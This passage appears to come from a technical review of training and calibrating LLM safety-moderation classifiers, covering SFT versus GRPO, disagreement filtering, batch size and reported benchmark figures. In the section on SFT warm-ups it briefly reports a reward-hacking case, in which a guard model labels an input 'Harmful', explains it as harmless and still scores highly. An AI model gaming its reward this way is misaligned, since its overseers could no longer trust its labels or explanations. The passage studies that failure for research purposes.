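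Batch calibration failed most clearly when the labels were unbalanced. On SimpleSafetyTests, where every prompt is unsafe, it raised Llama Guard 3's ECE from 7.6 to 24.9 points. On a live platform, where violations are rare, a method that expects a balanced batch would make the opposite error, treating the many "harmless" predictions as a bias and pushing scores towards "violation".

Temperature scaling worked poorly partly because of the choice of validation data. Liu, Huang and colleagues chose each model's temperature on XSTest and applied it to all the other datasets. For the first Llama Guard, this cut the ECE on XSTest from 20.5 to 9.4 points. On the other six prompt datasets, the average ECE fell only from 29.8 to 29.1, and on OpenAI's dataset it rose from 9.0 to 12.0. A moderation team should therefore fit the temperature on its own recent posts and refit it when the kinds of violation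 change.

Averaging and rescaling can work together if the averaging comes first. Averaging can improve the ranking of the posts, and a correction fitted to the averaged scores can then account for errors that all the traces share. If 85% of the posts with unanimous "violation" votes turn out to be violations, their corrected score should be about 0.85. Checking this requires expert labels. With 200 labelled posts in that group, the standard error of the 85% estimate is about 2.5 percentage points.

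## Choice of starting model, training examples and batch size

On Task1 at Meta, a larger batch raised R@P90 by 67 points, more than any reward term or scoring method in the same paper. Developers also have to choose a starting model, the posts to train on and the number of rollouts per post. Most of the evidence on these choices concerns accuracy, and few studies also report how the reasoning traces or scores changed.

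### Hundreds of labels against tens of thousands

Liu and colleagues at Meta gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B increasing amounts of SFT on each of their three tasks. They tested the model after SFT alone and again after a round of reinforcement learning on a few hundred posts. Reinforcement learning with no SFT beforehand often matched or beat SFT on tens of thousands of examples. After SFT on thousands of examples, adding reinforcement learning typically raised R@P90 by 5 to 15 points. This gain kept shrinking as SFT reached tens of thousands of examples.

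Liu and colleagues attribute the shrinking gain to heavy SFT, which they say ties the model to the patterns it has learned, so it explores fewer alternatives. GRPO would then have fewer groups with both right and wrong labels to learn from. If a model labels each post correctly in 80% of its rollouts, 83% of its groups of eight contain both, compared with only 15% if it is right 98% of the time. But a model that is right 98% of the time also has little left to learn, so a smaller gain doesn't prove that SFT did any harm.

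The paper claims that reinforcement learning is 10 to 100 times as data-efficient as SFT. The factor of 10 comes from the comparison above, a few hundred posts against tens of thousands. The factor of 100 appears to be that figure multiplied by about 11, the ratio from another experiment in which 61 selected posts from Task1 trained a different model, Qwen3-8B, as well as all 677 did. The results table for that experiment has no SFT run, so the factor of 100 doesn't come from a direct comparison.

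Even the factor of 10 may not be due to the training method alone. Liu and colleagues chose the posts for reinforcement learning in the same way as those for their ground-truth standard. Experts at Meta need months to label a few thousand posts, so the tens of thousands of SFT examples probably had cheaper and less reliable labels. A fair test would use both methods on the same 661 posts, but the paper's text doesn't report that comparison.

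SFT can also work with few examples if they contain worked reasoning. Sreedhar and colleagues trained their Llama guard model on random subsets of a public safety dataset, with reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. Average F1 was 0.746 with 500 examples and 0.840 with 5,000, almost the same as the 0.841 from the full dataset. When they trained on 500 examples for 50 passes, F1 reached 0.828, close to the 0.832 of a model trained on the full dataset with labels alone. Reasoning traces and repeated passes therefore greatly reduced the number of examples needed, without any reinforcement learning. Each example contains more information than a label, though, because it includes an explanation written by a much larger model.

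### What an SFT warm-up adds

He and colleagues seem to contradict Meta's result. They found that models given SFT before reinforcement learning (a "warm-up") were on average 18.18% more accurate, in relative terms, than models trained by reinforcement learning alone. The average hides large differences between their four public datasets:

| Dataset | RL alone | SFT alone | SFT, then RL | Relative gain from warm-up |
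|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 76.9% | 94.2% | 94.5% | 22.9% |
| Types of edit | 62.3% | 85.1% | 85.9% | 37.9% |
| App descriptions | 59.8% | 63.8% | 64.9% | 8.6% |
| News headlines | 61.9% | 63.3% | 64.0% | 3.4% |

(On the edit dataset, the model trained by reinforcement learning alone gave reasons first, and the warmed-up model gave the class first. If both give reasons first, the gain is 37.5%, so the mismatch hardly matters.)

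SFT alone beat reinforcement learning alone on all four datasets, the opposite of what often happened at Meta. One difference is that Meta's prompt contains the moderation rules, and a model that reads them can already label many posts correctly. Most of the prompts that He and colleagues tried don't define the classes, so the model has to learn from the labels how the annotators distinguished, for example, anger from another negative emotion. With SFT, the model sees the correct class for every example, but with a label-only reward it learns only whether its own guess was right.

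In a binary task, this hardly matters, because a reward of 0 means the other label was correct. With 120 classes, as in the app descriptions, a reward of 0 rules out only one of them. But the warm-up helped much less with the app descriptions than with the emotions, so the number of classes can't be the main explanation.

The two claims are also about different quantities. Meta's factor of 10 to 100 compares how many labels two methods need to reach a similar score, while the 18.18% compares the final accuracy of two models that were both trained with reinforcement learning. A method can reach a decent score with few labels and still do better after SFT on more labels.

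In GSPR, Li and colleagues tested the warm-up on guard models, using the 1,383 reasoning traces from Gemini. The table shows accuracy on the safety label and average output length, on test sets from the same sources as the training data.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B, words | Qwen3-8B, accuracy | Qwen3-8B, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 142 | 83.9% | 371 |
| SFT alone | 81.9% | 291 | 82.7% | 375 |
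| RL alone | 82.3% | 93 | 84.1% | 172 |
| SFT, then RL | 85.7% | 34 | 86.4% | 78 |

On Qwen2.5-7B, the gain from using both stages was nearly the sum of their separate gains. On Qwen3-8B, SFT alone lowered accuracy by 1.2 points and reinforcement learning alone raised it by 0.2, but together they raised it by 2.5. The starting model matters even more for naming the category of risk. On that task, adding the SFT warm-up to reinforcement learning gained 24 points on Qwen2.5-7B but only 4 on Qwen3-8B, which was already good at the task before training.

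The warm-up did not stop the traces from shrinking. It made the outputs longer at first, but after reinforcement learning they were less than half as long as those of the models that had skipped it. This also counts against an argument in *ProGuard* (2025), which describes a guard model for text and images. *ProGuard* skips SFT because it argues that imitating another model's traces narrows the range of reasoning and often leads to verbose thoughts once reinforcement learning begins. In GSPR, SFT followed by reinforcement learning produced the shortest outputs of all, though a reward that discouraged rambling may have contributed.

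A warm-up did improve the form of the traces, which stayed orderly at Meta and nearly always in one language in GSPR, but it doesn't rule out reward hacking. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) trains a guard model by SFT and then by GRPO on separate examples. The paper warns that a reward for overlapping keywords lets the model label an input "Harmful", describe it as harmless in the explanation, and still score highly. It instead bases the reward on a language model's comparison of the whole output with the reference. The paper also found that heavy SFT made the model flag more harmless inputs.

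None of these studies compares calibration between starting models.

### Training only on posts that divide the model

GRPO learns only from mixed groups, so Liu and colleagues looked for posts that would produce them, a method they call disagreement filtering. Before training, they had Qwen3-8B label each of 677 Task1 posts six times, twice at each of three temperatures (0.7, 1.0 and 1.3). Posts whose labels differed went into the disagreement set. They called a post easy if all six labels were right and hard if all six were wrong.

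With a label-only reward, a post with five right labels out of six gives each of them an advantage of +0.45 and the wrong one −2.24, while easy and hard posts give zero as long as the rollouts keep agreeing. Liu and colleagues then trained on different parts of the data:

| Training posts | Number | PRAUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 677 | 0.85 | 0.87 (0.86–0.89) |
| Disagreement and easy | 601 | 0.84 | 0.86 (0.84–0.87) |
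| Easy | 566 | 0.80 | 0.79 (0.77–0.81) |
| Disagreement | 61 | 0.90 | 0.88 (0.86–0.89) |

Liu and colleagues count 76 hard, 61 disagreement and 566 easy posts, which makes 703, or 26 more than the total of 677. The 601 posts in the second row equal the total minus the 76 hard ones, and subtracting the 61 disagreement posts leaves only 540 easy ones. The figure of 566 is probably wrong, but it isn't clear which posts the easy-only run used.

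Training on 61 posts worked as well as training on all 677. This is plausible because the other posts mostly produce groups with no learning signal from the label, though some are useful. A post that the model gets right 90% of the time has a 53% chance of being classed as easy after six tries, and then a 57% chance of producing a mixed group in eight rollouts during training. Still, most of the information in the full set was probably in the disagreement posts, and filtering out the rest saved compute.

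Liu and colleagues also write that removing the hard posts consistently improved performance, but their table doesn't support this. F1 fell from 0.87 to 0.86 when only the hard posts were removed, and it recovered only when the easy posts were removed too.

PRAUC rose by five points while F1 rose by one, so the main benefit may be a better ranking of the posts. That would be relevant to the problem of extreme scores, but the PRAUC values have no uncertainty intervals and the paper doesn't show the distribution of scores for these runs. Training on posts the model was unsure about could also do harm, because a label-only reward pushes the rollouts for each post towards full agreement.

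Filtering could save labelling work as well as compute, because a team can check whether the model's six answers to a post differ without knowing the right one. The team could run the model on thousands of unlabelled posts and ask its experts to label only those on which the answers differ. Meta filtered posts that already had labels, so its experiment didn't save any of the experts' time.

### Hard posts and wrong labels

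A model's rollouts may disagree because a post is borderline, and reviewers also make mistakes on borderline posts. Suppose that 20 of the 677 labels are wrong, ten on clear-cut posts and ten on borderline ones. On the clear-cut posts, all six rollouts contradict the wrong label, so the filter classes these posts as hard and removes them. The ten mislabeled borderline posts stay, and their share rises from 1.5% of the original training set to 16% of the remaining 61 posts. On each of them, GRPO reinforces the rollouts that reach the wrong conclusion. Having a second expert check the 61 labels would be a sensible precaution and take little work.

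Sampling at high temperature adds another kind of noise. A third of Meta's filtering rollouts used a temperature of 1.3, which is in the range where parsing errors increased, so some posts may have entered the disagreement set because one output was garbled.

Sreedhar and colleagues designed their selection to separate difficult examples from mislabelled ones. They had a trained guard model answer each example four times. It got 85% of the examples right all four times. They kept those it got right two or three times and left out those it got right once or never. When they added extra copies of the selected examples to the training set and repeated SFT, performance rose by about 0.5%. Their rule protects better against wrong labels than Meta's, which also keeps posts that the model gets right only once in six tries. However, it also drops violations the model usually misses, which are the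 most useful examples for a classifier with low recall.

Other developers look for the cases that Meta removes. *BLM-Guard* (2026), a system for moderating video advertisements, samples four times at high temperature and collects the examples on which the model consistently fails. *GuardReasoner-Omni* also mines hard samples from its SFT model's outputs before GRPO. With a label-only reward, an example that the model always gets wrong gives no signal until a rollout reaches the right label. The reward in *BLM-Guard* includes a critique of the reasoning, so rollouts with the same wrong label can still score differently. As with Meta's four-part reward, training may then reinforce the best-argued wrong answer. Collecting consistent failures also picks up clear-cut posts that were mislabeled in the training data, which Meta's filter would remove.

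### Batch size and rollouts

On Task1, R@P90 was 0.18 with an effective batch size of 128, 0.81 with 1,024, and 0.85 with both 2,048 and 4,096. Liu and colleagues recommend at least 1,024. They define the effective batch size as the number of samples each GPU processes at once, times the number of GPUs, times the number of passes accumulated before each model update.

They don't say whether a sample is a post or a rollout. It is probably a rollout, since a batch of 1,024 posts would be larger than the whole Task1 training set. With eight rollouts per post, a batch of 128 then contains 16 posts. In the filtering experiment, only 9% of posts divided the model. At that rate, a batch of 16 posts contains 1.4 mixed groups on average, and 22% of batches contain none. A batch of 2,048 rollouts has 256 posts and about 23 mixed groups. With the small batch, one odd post or wrong label can determine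 the direction of an update, which would explain unstable training. (Rewards for length or quality would add some signal in the other groups.)

The results for different numbers of rollouts per post are less regular:

| Rollouts per post | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task1 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Task2 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

Liu and colleagues say the score improves smoothly with more rollouts and then levels off. That fits Task2, where the score hardly changes after 32 rollouts. But on Task1 it more than doubles between 32 and 64 rollouts and then falls by ten points. The table doesn't name the metric or give uncertainty intervals. If the metric is R@P90, a few posts near the threshold could cause changes this large.

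More rollouts per example should help most with rare answers. If a model outputs "yes" in only 1% of its rollouts, increasing the group size from eight to 64 raises the chance of at least one "yes" from 7.7% to 47%. Larger groups could therefore help a classifier that has nearly converged on always outputting "no". They also increase the influence of a lucky guess, because a single correct rollout among 64 gets an advantage of 7.9.

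The effects of batch size and rollouts may overlap. If the number of posts per batch stayed the same, more rollouts also meant a larger batch. If the batch size stayed the same, more rollouts meant fewer posts per batch, which could explain the drop at 128.

Both could also be confounded with the amount of training. In a separate experiment, R@P90 and PRAUC were low after 0.6 to 1.2 billion training tokens, rose sharply at 2.4 billion and levelled off from 4.8 billion. If Liu and colleagues ran the same number of updates with every batch size, the batch of 1,024 processed eight times as many tokens as the batch of 128, and the small batch may have needed more updates. At 4,600 tokens per second per GPU, the best speed they measured on Task2, 2.4 billion tokens take about 145 GPU-hours, which is little for a team that waits months for a few thousand expert labels.

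The paper reports neither F1 nor trace length by batch size. R@P90 can rise because the classifier makes fewer mistakes or because it ranks the same mistakes lower, so the rise from 0.18 to 0.85 doesn't show whether a larger batch made the scores less extreme.

### When GRPO made a guard model worse

In May 2025, Sreedhar and colleagues reported that the several guard models they trained with GRPO all did worse than models trained by SFT on DeepSeek-R1's traces. Their best attempt began with SFT on 5,000 examples and continued with GRPO on the difficult ones. F1 rose by 1% on one test of chatbot responses but fell by 1% to 2% on every other test, and the average fell by 1.1%.

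The experiments used 4 to 16 rollouts, temperatures from 0.6 to 1.4, several learning rates and KL coefficients from 0 to 0.03. The models trained by reinforcement learning generally missed more harmful content, so the experiments also varied the penalties for misses and false alarms. None of these changes made reinforcement learning outperform supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

Zheng and colleagues had more success with RSafe. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO and no SFT, using about 10,000 public examples, four rollouts per example and a batch size of 128. The table compares RSafe's F1 with the scores of the same model without reinforcement learning and of GuardReasoner-8B, an earlier guard model trained on reasoning traces for 127,000 examples.

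| Test set | Without RL | RSafe | GuardReasoner-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.668 | 0.728 | 0.708 |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.758 | 0.764 | 0.718 |
| Aegis | 0.819 | 0.849 | 0.835 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.840 | 0.921 | 0.917 |
| BeaverTails | 0.717 | 0.832 | 0.873 |
| XSTest | 0.374 | 0.816 | 0.875 |
| Unweighted average | 0.696 | 0.818 | 0.821 |

RSafe performs almost as well as GuardReasoner with less than a tenth of the training examples. Reinforcement learning raised RSafe's average score by 12 points, but 60% of that gain came from one benchmark, XSTest.

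RSafe's results differ from those of Sreedhar and colleagues largely because of the baseline. RSafe improved on a model that had no training for the task, while Sreedhar and colleagues' GRPO runs had to improve on a model that had learned from a far stronger one. In other work, too, reinforcement learning added less where SFT had used more data. In GSPR, GRPO added almost four points after SFT on 1,383 traces. At Alibaba, where SFT had used two million examples, the developers judged the gains marginal in the mode they needed and released the SFT model. The strength of the untrained model also matters. When Li and colleagues retrained RSafe on their own data, its safety accuracy exceeded the untrained model's by 5.9 points on Qwen2.5-7B but by only 0.1 points on Qwen3-8B.

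The training settings differ less clearly between the successes and the failure. RSafe succeeded with only four rollouts, so the 4 to 16 used by Sreedhar and colleagues were not necessarily too few, though Meta's results might suggest they were. Sreedhar and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both trained on posts where the model's answers were split, but got opposite results. Label quality could explain this, since Meta's labels came from its own experts and the public dataset combines human and machine annotation. So could the choice of model, since Meta, RSafe and GSPR all used Qwen models and the failed runs used Llama. Nobody has tested either explanation by changing only the labels or only the model.

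Class balance may also matter. Zheng and colleagues drew equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples from each source, and *ProGuard* also balances its training data. But balance doesn't guarantee high recall on unfamiliar content. RSafe had an accuracy of 82.8% and an F1 of 0.772 on WildGuardTest, which it had not trained on. The test has 1,689 prompts, of which 749 are harmful, so these figures imply that RSafe caught only about 66% of the harmful prompts, with a precision of about 94%. It caught about 52% of the harmful prompts that were written to deceive the model.

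Reinforcement learning may not have caused these misses. Llama Guard 3, which was trained by SFT, had the same F1 and nearly the same accuracy, so it must have missed about as many. When Zheng and colleagues put the test's list of harmful categories into RSafe's prompt, its recall rose to roughly 76% without further training. Some of the misses therefore happened because the prompt lacked those categories, and a team that sees low recall after GRPO should check the prompt before changing the training.
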